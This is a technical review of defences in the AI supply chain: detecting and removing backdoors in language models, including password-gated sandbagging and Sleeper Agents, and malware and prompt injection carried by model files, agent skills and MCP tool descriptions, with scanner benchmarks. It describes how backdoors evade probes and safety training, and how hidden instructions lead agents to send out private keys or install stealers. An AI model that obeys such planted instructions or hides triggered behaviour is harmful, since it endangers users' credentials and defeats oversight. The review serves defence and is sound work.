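A backdoor may also show in the model's internal representations, or activations, which can be read by a simple classifier called a probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probes worked even when their training examples were unrelated to the trigger.

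However, a probe can detect a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider such methods unrealistic for checking an unknown model, but operators could still use a probe to monitor a deployed model and stop it when the backdoor activates. They would need to know the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide.

An attacker who expects a probe can train the model to evade it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes backdoor training that penalizes differences between activations on triggered and clean inputs, which can defeat detectors that rely on activation patterns. The paper's own detector doesn't rely on them and still separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly. A backdoor learned in pretraining may be hard to detect even if the attacker doesn't try to hide it. *Language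 Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models that switch language after a trigger and suggests that such backdoors may use the model's normal circuits, in which case a search for abnormal activity would miss them.

### Comparing two versions of a model

A company that has the model from before a suspect fine-tuning run can compare it with the fine-tuned version. This is called model diffing, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies it to backdoors. Comparing the two versions' answers won't reveal much without the trigger, so the useful differences are in the weights and activations. Model diffing also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original model, since both versions have it.

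*BackFlush* (2026) compares how easily two models learn a new backdoor. A model that already has one starts with a lower error when the tester tries to add another. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, this gap appeared whether the suspect model had one backdoor or nine. The tester needs a clean model for comparison and must be able to train both. Results from such a small model are also weak evidence of how often the test would raise false alarms across a registry of varied models.

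### Blind audits

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves. In a blind audit, one team prepares the models and another tries to find what is wrong with them. Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) followed their example in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, but added harmless decoys to measure how often the auditors raised false alarms.

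Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability in a test. For an audit, one team fine-tuned five copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had full access to the weights but at first couldn't train the models. After 160 hours, they had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

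The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the model they had missed. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance. The result is more encouraging for a developer who mainly wants to remove the sandbagging, because training did so every time.

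This success may not extend to ordinary backdoors. The auditors could see the low scores and knew which tests to train on, whereas an ordinary backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears. Taylor and colleagues also caution that sandbagging controlled by a password may be easier to undo than other kinds.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. It had more success with behaviours planted through made-up documents than through demonstrations. This is somewhat reassuring because Hu's team found that documents stating a rule are the better way to plant a command. But a command tied to one trigger gives an auditor fewer chances to notice it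 than a loyalty, which can influence many conversations.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, meaning any test whose running time stays within a fixed power of the model's size. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

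Suppose the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The firm can add a hidden check that treats part of each application as a digital signature and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the bank can't find even one application on which the backdoored model differs from one without the backdoor. The method works for any classifier. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

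A bank that can read the weights might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger but narrower proof for this case, in which the firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. To distinguish these from truly random numbers, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. *What progress have we made on automated auditing* points out that the proof covers only random-feature models and wide networks with a single hidden layer. Training normally changes the starting numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea, under further cryptographic assumptions, to language models and to networks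 whose supplier has deliberately scrambled their inner workings.

Practical scanners can still be useful despite these proofs, which concern a supplier who controls the training. Someone who only posts poisoned comments can't add a signature check or choose the starting numbers. The backdoors that Microsoft's scanner caught left plenty of evidence. But a clean test result doesn't prove that an untrusted supplier's model is safe, especially if the customer can only send it prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, including its source of random numbers.

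### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Early attempts to remove backdoors with more training on clean data had discouraging results. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then applied standard safety training. Fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training also made them harder to detect.

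Hubinger's finding shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that every backdoor will. Later experiments gave mixed results. Souly's team nearly erased a backdoor with 100,000 clean examples, while clean post-training strengthened the one that Hu's team had planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

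Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, developed a method for developers who fine-tune on data they don't fully trust. The developer adds four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of random words, and trains on the mixture. The aim is for the model to handle all triggers, including the attacker's, in a similar way. The developer then trains the model to ignore the known triggers, which should weaken the unknown one too. This second stage uses 128 examples that someone has checked by hand, and minimises:

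error(*x*, *y*) − λ·log σ(π(*y* | *x*ₐ) / π(*y*ₐ | *x*ₐ))

The first part trains the model to keep giving the right answer *y* to a normal instruction *x*. In the second part, *x*ₐ is the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers, *y*ₐ is the string of random words, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and σ is a standard function that keeps the value between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes the right answer more likely than the random words even when the instruction contains a trigger.

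Kim and Lee tested this on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, with 20% of the data poisoned to make the model rude after a trigger. The table shows the share of 218 test prompts containing the trigger that got a rude response from Llama2-7B.

| Defence | Rare token | Grammatical pattern | Inserted sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| More training on 128 clean examples | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.3% | 1.8% |
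| Mixing in weights from a clean model, then clean training | 10.1% | 80.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Merging triggers | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

After the repair, a newer model, Qwen3-8B, answered 77% to 81% of ordinary prompts satisfactorily, down from 78% to 85% before it. A model that never saw poison answered 90% satisfactorily. A more serious problem is that the method can fail without the developer noticing, because a developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't directly measure whether the attack still works. With six of the developer's triggers instead of four, the attack succeeded on 39% to 97% of test prompts in a smaller Qwen model. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to react to anything unusual. The method also requires control of the fine-tuning run, and Kim and Lee didn't test it on models with several attackers' triggers.

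Pruning removes the neurons that a backdoor seems to depend on, but it can remove the wrong ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) split the activations of 1- and 8-billion-parameter models into separate features and could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. However, some features that responded to the trigger had no effect on what the model did next, so deleting them would leave the backdoor working. Other repairs make the model's ordinary text worse, as happened in *BackFlush*, which cut attack success from 95–99% to 1–4%.

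*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains the model to reveal its own trigger, then fine-tunes it to respond normally when that trigger appears. This reduced attack success by 73% on average across five types of backdoor. Knowing the trigger also lets the developer block it in incoming requests, but blocking the exact string may not be enough, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the same backdoor.

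### When a test raises suspicion but finds no trigger

Testers will probably often notice something odd about a model without being able to recover a trigger. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their backdoored models, which were also easier to jailbreak in general, but hard to recover the triggers. In such cases, the developer should first run the same test on a clean model from the same family with similar fine-tuning. If the clean model looks just as odd, the result is little evidence of a backdoor.

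If the suspicion holds up, phrases that resemble the trigger can narrow the search, even if they don't set off the backdoor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was applied to a model that turns hostile after a marker containing the word "deployment". It didn't find the exact trigger, and none of the phrases it ranked highest set off the backdoor, but those phrases were about being deployed. A tester could vary the spelling, punctuation and position of such phrases. For an agent, the tester should also replay real tasks with the locations, account names and file paths of the customers an attacker would most want to target.

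A developer who suspects a backdoor can check the provenance records to find which supplier or dataset was added between the last unsuspicious version and this one, then retrain without it. This is usually safer than repairing the model, because a repair is hard to verify without knowing the trigger. If retraining is too expensive, the developer can plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and check that the repair removes it, although the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove. Until the model has been retrained or repaired, it shouldn't have access to passwords, customer files or the command line. A company that downloaded the model and has no records should replace it with one from a supplier who can show how they trained it.

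## How model files and plugins carry malware

Even a model file from a trustworthy supplier can carry malware, and so can any plugins added later. Most of this malware is an ordinary type called a stealer, which copies saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to a criminal.

### Model files that run code

Python programmers often save data with pickle, a format built into the language. Pickle can store almost any Python object, including a whole model with its layers and settings. A pickle file contains a list of steps for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter carries them out when someone loads the file.

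*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky steps into those that import a function from Python or an installed library, those that call a function, and those that change an existing object. A normal model file might import and call the function that builds a table of weights, while a malicious file can import and call the function that runs operating system commands. The interpreter treats both the same way. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker adds steps to the start of a file so that loading the model deletes everything on the developer's computer. Malware that steals data would be less obvious, because the rest of the file could still load a working model.

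The safetensors format, which the model registry Hugging Face introduced in 2022, leaves out the instructions for building the model. A safetensors file has a header listing the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The file can't import or call anything, so the program that opens it must already contain the code to build the model. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, also stores only data.

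Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (project folders) created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one file had 7.2 million downloads a month. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the files unsafe, but Qin and colleagues count all 21 as harmless. The presence of a pickle file is therefore not evidence of an attack, but anyone who opens one is trusting its publisher with access to their whole computer.

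Pickle persists partly for compatibility. Maintainers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older software, according to *PickleBall* (2025), so a developer has to check that the safetensors copy is the one being loaded. Restricted loaders, which allow only approved functions, make pickle safer but reject some harmless models. The loader proposed in *PickleBall* failed on 51 of 252 harmless models.

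### What safetensors doesn't prevent

Safetensors protects only the weights, and a model usually comes with other files. If a model has an unusual design, its publisher may supply Python code for building it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the user switches on an option called "trust remote code". Once the user does that, the code can run malware even if the weights are in the safetensors format.

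Many models also come with a chat template, a short piece of text with simple programming commands that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. GGUF model files often include the template. Someone who controls the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation, and badly written loading software may execute code from it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites earlier research that lists prompt templates among possible injection points.

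The loading software can also have bugs. The same study mentions "archive slip", in which a compressed file contains file names that point outside the folder where the user unpacks it. A program that doesn't check these names then overwrites files elsewhere on the computer.

An attacker can also ask the user to run a program. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the security company HiddenLayer found on Hugging Face in May 2026. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to start it with a supplied script. The script first printed fake training results. A function whose name suggested a checksum test then fetched a command from a public text-storage site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed malware that collected browser passwords, Discord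 accounts, wallets and screenshots. On other systems, it failed without an error message.

The fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Two weeks earlier, another account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, so a user who checked only for a safe format could still have chosen one of these repositories.

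Malicious uploads seem to be rare for a registry that hosts millions of models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* cites MalHug, a detection project that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. However, that total includes only what the project's tool could recognise.

### What skills and MCP servers contain

The main file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md, contains a description of the skill and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and settings. The agent reads the description and loads the full instructions when the skill seems to fit a task.

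A skill runs with the agent's permissions. According to Snyk (2026), which sells security tools, a skill in the agent OpenClaw can use the command line, read and change files, find stored credentials and send messages through the user's accounts. It can also write to the agent's memory, where an instruction may remain after the user deletes the skill. OpenClaw did not sandbox skills by default.

An MCP server provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The user's AI application shows this list to the model, which chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The server then runs the tool and returns the result. A server on the user's own computer normally runs with that user's permissions, so it can read files its tools don't need. A remote server can't read the user's disk directly, but it receives whatever the agent sends and has any access the user has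 granted it, for example to an email account.

### Four ways for a plugin to do harm

Some plugins contain malicious code. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes two working skills for searching Polymarket, a betting site. Around line 180 of the code, a hidden command gave the attacker control of the user's computer whenever the user ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent out the file containing the agent's access keys.

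MCP servers can hide hostile code too. In September 2025, security researchers exposed an unofficial package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had released several harmless versions before adding a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

Attackers also use plugins to trick users into installing malware themselves. The skill's folder may contain no harmful code, only a professional-looking page with instructions for getting another program that the user supposedly needs first. The user downloads the malware from a different site, so a scanner that checks only the skill won't detect it.

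A plugin's author can also include instructions for the agent. Trend Micro, another security company, tested a skill with a fake requirement of this kind in OpenClaw. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, it identified the trick and stopped. When it ran on GPT-4o, an older model, it either installed the program silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. The danger a skill poses to a customer can therefore depend on which model runs the agent.

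The fourth method puts malicious instructions in the description of an MCP tool. Because the model reads the descriptions to choose a tool, an instruction in one of them can influence it even if it never uses that tool. Invariant Labs, a security firm, demonstrated the method in April 2025 with a tool that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the agent to read the user's private keys first and include them as an extra input. The application didn't show the full description, so the tool looked like an ordinary calculator to the user. A description can also change how the agent uses tools from other, legitimate servers, for instance with an instruction to send all email to a new address.

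Attacks through instructions to the agent or tool descriptions don't need conventional malware. An attacker normally needs a program on the victim's computer to read files and send them out, but an agent can already do both. The attacker only has to supply text, which can be as ordinary as a request to include a file. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues call this "malicious natural-language software" in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* and point out that people can write it without knowing how to program.

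In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two skills that used agents to make money for the people behind them. One was presented as a tool for comparing banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 financial products from the author's website and recommend them with links that earned the author a commission. The author could change the list at any time. The other skill had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator bought the token first, at the lowest price, and could sell it once outsiders mistook the agents' coordinated buying for real demand.

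It is hard to tell how common text-only attacks are. Beurer-Kellner's team at Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills and found malicious code patterns in all of them, while 91% also used prompt injection. Attackers may prefer to combine the two, or the reviewers may have recognised malicious skills mainly by their code.

### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw's skills. At the start of 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, The Hacker News reported. New skills rose from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500 a day by early February, according to Snyk, too many to review by hand. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* dates the first 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January.

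Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. They found 341 malicious ones, and Yomtov verified each himself. Of these, 335 used almost the same fake prerequisite and seemed to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Each skill's page listed a helper program as a requirement. Windows users got a program that recorded their keystrokes, inside a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't scan. Mac users got a script that downloaded Atomic Stealer when pasted into the Terminal. Atomic Stealer copies system passwords, browser data and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

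The attackers designed some of the skills to attract people with something to steal. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools and 34 posing as betting bots for Polymarket. Others, such as 57 YouTube tools, were meant to attract a wide audience. Another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. Koi didn't count victims, so it isn't known how many people lost anything.

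In response, ClawHub's operators added a button for reporting skills and later introduced automatic scanning. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May. Both used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the campaign, with a new server and a different stealer. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

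### Why the counts differ

Nearly all the figures on malicious skills come from companies that sell protection against them. Koi announced a free scanning tool in the same post as its findings, Snyk promoted several products, and Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's software. The figures may still be right, but these companies gain from large numbers, and news reports tend to repeat the number without the method. For instance, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) and VPNCentral's *OpenClaw Supply Chain Attack* both report researchers' counts, and VPNCentral's is about five times ThaiCERT's.

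| Source | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | Over 230 | ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February |
| Koi, first report | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | All of ClawHub, early February |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Its search of skill registries, starting with ClawHub |
| Snyk | 76 of 3,984 (2%) | Skills confirmed by hand, early February |
| Bitdefender, as cited by Unit 42 | About 17% | The skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks |
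| Koi, update | 824 of over 10,700 (under 8%) | ClawHub, 16 February |
| VPNCentral | 1,184 | Skills that researchers found on ClawHub |

The estimates differ partly because they were made on different dates. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share of the registry fell from 12% to under 8% because the registry grew even faster. Bitdefender's 17% is a share of the skills it analysed, so it applies to the whole registry only if those skills were typical.

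Definitions matter more. Snyk's count of 76 includes only skills that a person confirmed as malicious, but its scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and some weakness in 1,467 (36.8%). A weakness can be an accident, such as a password left in the skill. Snyk's headline refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", which its own text contradicts. Its detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub, close to Koi's 12%, so the two companies may have seen many of the same skills and differed mainly in how many they confirmed. Scanner settings can also change a figure greatly. Snyk first reported passwords and keys in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, but the later write-up by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gives 0.7%.

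A count also depends on whether it includes skills that the registry has removed. Snyk found 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, but only eight were still available when it published its findings. Snyk also counted skills republished under new names separately, and one attacker had produced more than 40 from the same pattern.

Two other totals in circulation, 472 and 1,184, probably differ from Koi's for the same reasons. The larger one may include everything attackers ever uploaded. Koi's first result was that about one skill in eight was malicious, at a time when almost nobody checked them. For a company deciding whether to allow skills, that result is more useful than the exact total.

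### TrojanPony

A later campaign relied less on fake prerequisites. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), which summarises a report by the company AIR Security, attackers had been publishing altered copies of popular skills for coding agents since July 2026. One original, called ponytail, makes an agent write as little code as possible. The "improved" copy did the same but also installed a program called MopsStealer on Windows computers.

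The copy contained a genuine but renamed update program from the text editor Notepad++. The program had a valid digital signature, so it would pass a signature check. When it started, it loaded a malicious library (a file of shared code) that the attackers had put in its folder. The library set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore certain folders and then installed the stealer. Some of the fake skills triggered this during installation, and another did so every time the agent used it.

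On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public GitHub repositories containing the malware. They included 413 copies of the fake skills, a fake PC version of the game GTA VI with 50 copies made by automated accounts, three fake AI applications, and 20 repositories that belonged to a real developer. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that this is a count of repositories, not infected computers. Copying a repository takes one click, so the 413 copies don't show how many victims there were.

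Popularity did not indicate safety here either. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that five of the fakes appeared on GitHub's trending list with a combined 2,482 stars. AIR Security thinks the attackers very probably bought the stars. A fake copy of ponytail was also listed on skills.sh, a large directory of skills, and had passed automated checks there by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. It was still listed on 29 November, three days after the report.

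### Poisoned software for AI developers

Attackers also disguise malware as ordinary software that AI developers are likely to want. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Netskope tracked that summer. The attackers copied well-known repositories, then added malware in a subfolder or changed the download links in the installation instructions. Developers trusted the copies because the front page still looked authentic and listed the original contributor. Some of the fake tools used the names of Claude and ComfyUI, a program for generating images.

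The download contained four files, none of which looked dangerous alone. One was a renamed interpreter, and another was a text file with scrambled code for it to run. Netskope points out that automated scanners tend to check files one at a time and can miss a program split this way. Once running, the malware took a screenshot, sent it to the attackers and downloaded a data-stealing program. The malware looked up its server's address on a blockchain, so the attackers could switch servers without changing the malware on infected machines.

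The same criminals may be working through several registries at once. HiddenLayer traced the fake Privacy Filter to a server that had also distributed other malware, known from a lookalike package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. HiddenLayer says the two campaigns may be linked but hasn't proved it.

Downloading only from the original author protects a developer against lookalikes, but not against an attacker who has taken over the author's account. The 20 genuine repositories in TrojanPony, one of which had 3,300 stars, all belonged to one developer whose GitHub access token the attackers had stolen. ThreatRoundup reports that the attackers added the malware to these repositories, along with an automated job that sent the repositories' stored passwords and keys to a Telegram chat. The attackers could use the stolen keys to infect other genuine projects.

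## Scanning model files and plugins before installation

A company should scan each model file or plugin before installing it, whoever published it, because attackers can take over a genuine author's account. Hidden code, instructions to the agent and fake prerequisites leave different evidence, so a thorough scan has several steps, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

### The order of checks

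1. Identify the publisher and the exact version. Record the source repository, the version and a checksum, and check that the address still belongs to the original author. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found 121 skills in two directories that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. Anyone could have registered the former owners' account names and put new content at the old addresses. (The team registered the names itself to prevent this.)
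2. Match known malware. Compare the files with databases of malware that others have already reported. This takes seconds and seldom raises a false alarm, but it misses new malware and fake prerequisites.
3. Inspect the code and file structure without running anything. Look for code that reads passwords, contacts unfamiliar servers or unscrambles hidden text, and for files whose contents don't match their names.
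4. Read the written instructions, and ask whether each action fits the plugin's stated purpose.
5. Run the item in a sandbox with fake credentials, and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the servers it contacts.
6. Send doubtful cases to a person, together with the evidence from the earlier steps.

Reviewers should do the fourth step on the raw file, because an agent may read text that is hidden on the formatted page. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in test skills using comments that web pages don't display, zero-width characters, or lookalike letters from other alphabets. Hiding an instruction makes the attack less likely to work. About 63% of these skills passed the team's check that the attack worked, compared with 90% when the whole document supported the malicious instruction. A reviewer can have a program list all comments and unusual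 characters before reading the rest.

### What rules, language models and sandboxes can see

A static rule flags any file that matches a pattern, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Rules are fast and always give the same result, but they can't show why the command is there. Many legitimate tools install themselves this way, and many legitimate skills read an access key to log in to the service they were written for.

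A language model can check whether a skill's actions fit its purpose. It may recognise that a weather skill needs to contact a weather service but doesn't need to open the user's password store. However, the model can only infer what the code would do, and the text it reviews may contain instructions meant to influence it.

A sandbox run shows what the item did, including behaviour that was hard to find in the code, but only for that run. A skill may need a real account, a certain date or a particular request before it does any harm.

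Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured what each kind of evidence adds. They collected 700 skills, developed a scanner on 560 of them and tested it on the other 140, of which 80 were malicious and 60 harmless. The scanner's static layer uses 58,674 public rules, about half the number they started with, because the rest were duplicates or unusable.

For the sandbox, they gave each skill to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 and let it work for up to five minutes with made-up inputs. The agent had orders to skip anything dangerous, such as sending out real credentials, and to note what the skill had asked for. A program then gave each suspicious pattern a severity of 40, 70 or 100 and multiplied it by a factor for the quality of the evidence. The factor is 1 for behaviour that the sandbox recorded, 0.85 for a dangerous instruction that is clearly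 in the skill but that the agent skipped, and 0.45 for a vague remark by the agent with no source in the skill. The total is:

score = min(100, highest pattern score + 0.1 × sum of the other pattern scores + bonus)

Independent pieces of evidence add a bonus of up to 15 points. If a skill contains an instruction to upload passwords and the agent skips it, that pattern scores 100 × 0.85 = 85, well over the threshold of 35. A vague remark scores at most 25, so it can't put a skill over the threshold by itself. The team didn't test how much the results depend on these numbers.

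Finally, a group of language models weighed the evidence and gave a verdict. The team repeated this last stage with different evidence.

| Evidence given to the language models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most. With rule matches alone, the models passed far too many malicious skills, perhaps because they treated the lack of a serious match as evidence that a skill was harmless. The test set is small, though, so with 5 false alarms among 60 harmless skills, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 18%. Each skill also ran in the sandbox only once, and a second run might have gone differently.

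One of the five false alarms was a skill for looking up research. Its installation instructions used a download-and-run command from the software's real vendor, and its code sent an access key to the service the key was for. The sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, and one finding in the report described the command as harmless. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92. A reviewer who read the findings as well as the verdict could have corrected this in a few minutes.

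Reading every skill in full with a good language model takes a lot of compute when a registry is large. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) reduce the computation by splitting each skill into short passages and ranking them with a very small model. The model ranks passages by attention, a measure of how strongly each one influences its processing. The researchers assume that an instruction has to attract attention to take effect, so a malicious one should rank near the top. A larger model then judges only the top passages. In a test with 21 malicious skills, the ten highest-ranked passages included the malicious one in 95% of cases, compared with 86% for a keyword search.

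Etteib and colleagues ran the system on about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces. They reviewed 359 of the skills it flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious, 82 of which posed as harmless tools. Another 80 were tools for attacking other people's systems, which may be dangerous to own but don't attack the user. The method doesn't cover malicious code in scripts, so it can replace only the fourth step.

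### Scanners for model files

A scanner for pickle files identifies the functions that a file would import and call, without loading the file, and compares them with lists of dangerous or approved functions. Some harmless models use functions that look dangerous, which helps explain the 21 false alarms that Qin's team found on Hugging Face.

Scanners can also miss malware if they read a file differently from the program that loads it. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were damaged. The registry's scanner, Picklescan, could only scan valid files, so it stopped with an error. Python's loader runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damage. The fix made Picklescan examine damaged files too.

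A scanner error should not be treated as a pass. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran three scanners on 9,740 skills. Three of the 29,220 scans failed, one of them on a file of about 21 megabytes, and the paper recorded these as "no result". An installation system should hold such items back until somebody has looked at them.

### Why the same scanner gets such different results

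Cisco offers a free Skill Scanner, which combines rules with code analysis and can also call a language model. In three benchmarks from 2026, its recall ranges from 2.5% to 92.7%.

| Benchmark | Settings | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model; any alert counts | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With Qwen3 8B; the scanner's own verdict | 85% (68 of 80) | 67% (40 of 60) |
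| Guo and colleagues | No language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | SKILL.md only, no language model; medium alerts and above count | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, but only high and critical alerts count | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, on skills from three sources only | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Different alert thresholds explain part of the range. Truong-Le's team counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised any alert, while Wang's main setting counted only alerts of high severity or above. Lowering Wang's threshold to medium doubled the recall and tripled the false positive rate.

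The scanner also had less to examine in Wang's test, because the team gave it only the file SKILL.md to match the input of the study's text classifiers. It therefore could not examine malicious scripts elsewhere in the folder. The team also ran it with an older version of a rule-matching library than Cisco specifies. The 2.5% figure shows how little this configuration finds in the written instructions alone, and is a poor estimate of how the scanner performs on complete skills.

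Adding a language model had opposite effects on detection in the other two studies. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones. With GPT-5.4 mini, it caught far more malicious skills but also flagged over a third of the harmless ones. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim that a scanner "uses AI" without knowing which model it uses.

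The benchmarks overlap in their malicious skills, since Guo's collection supplied half of Truong-Le's and nearly half of Wang's. The harmless skills differ more. Guo's are the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, all of which had passed the registry's own screening. Two thirds of Truong-Le's come from a curated list that nobody had checked for this purpose, so a few of the alarms counted as false could be correct.

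#### VirusTotal on real and generated attacks

The choice of malicious skills most affected the results of VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus programs. In Guo's benchmark, VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all malicious skills but 87.9% of those found on public registries.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 real-world malicious skills, of which 86% used fake prerequisites and 81% came from two accounts. They therefore generated another 3,214 to cover attacks that criminals have rarely used. They included a generated skill only if it worked when a coding agent loaded it in a sandbox. For attacks on the agent's behaviour, which leave no trace in the system's records, a language model judged the result and also accepted skills when the agent noticed the attack and refused.

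VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the wild skills that delivered malware, by far the largest group, but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials by other means. It caught about 7% of the skills that didn't come from the wild. Both headline figures are correct. The higher one fairly estimates how well VirusTotal performed against the campaigns of early 2026, but detection could fall towards the lower one if attackers changed their methods.

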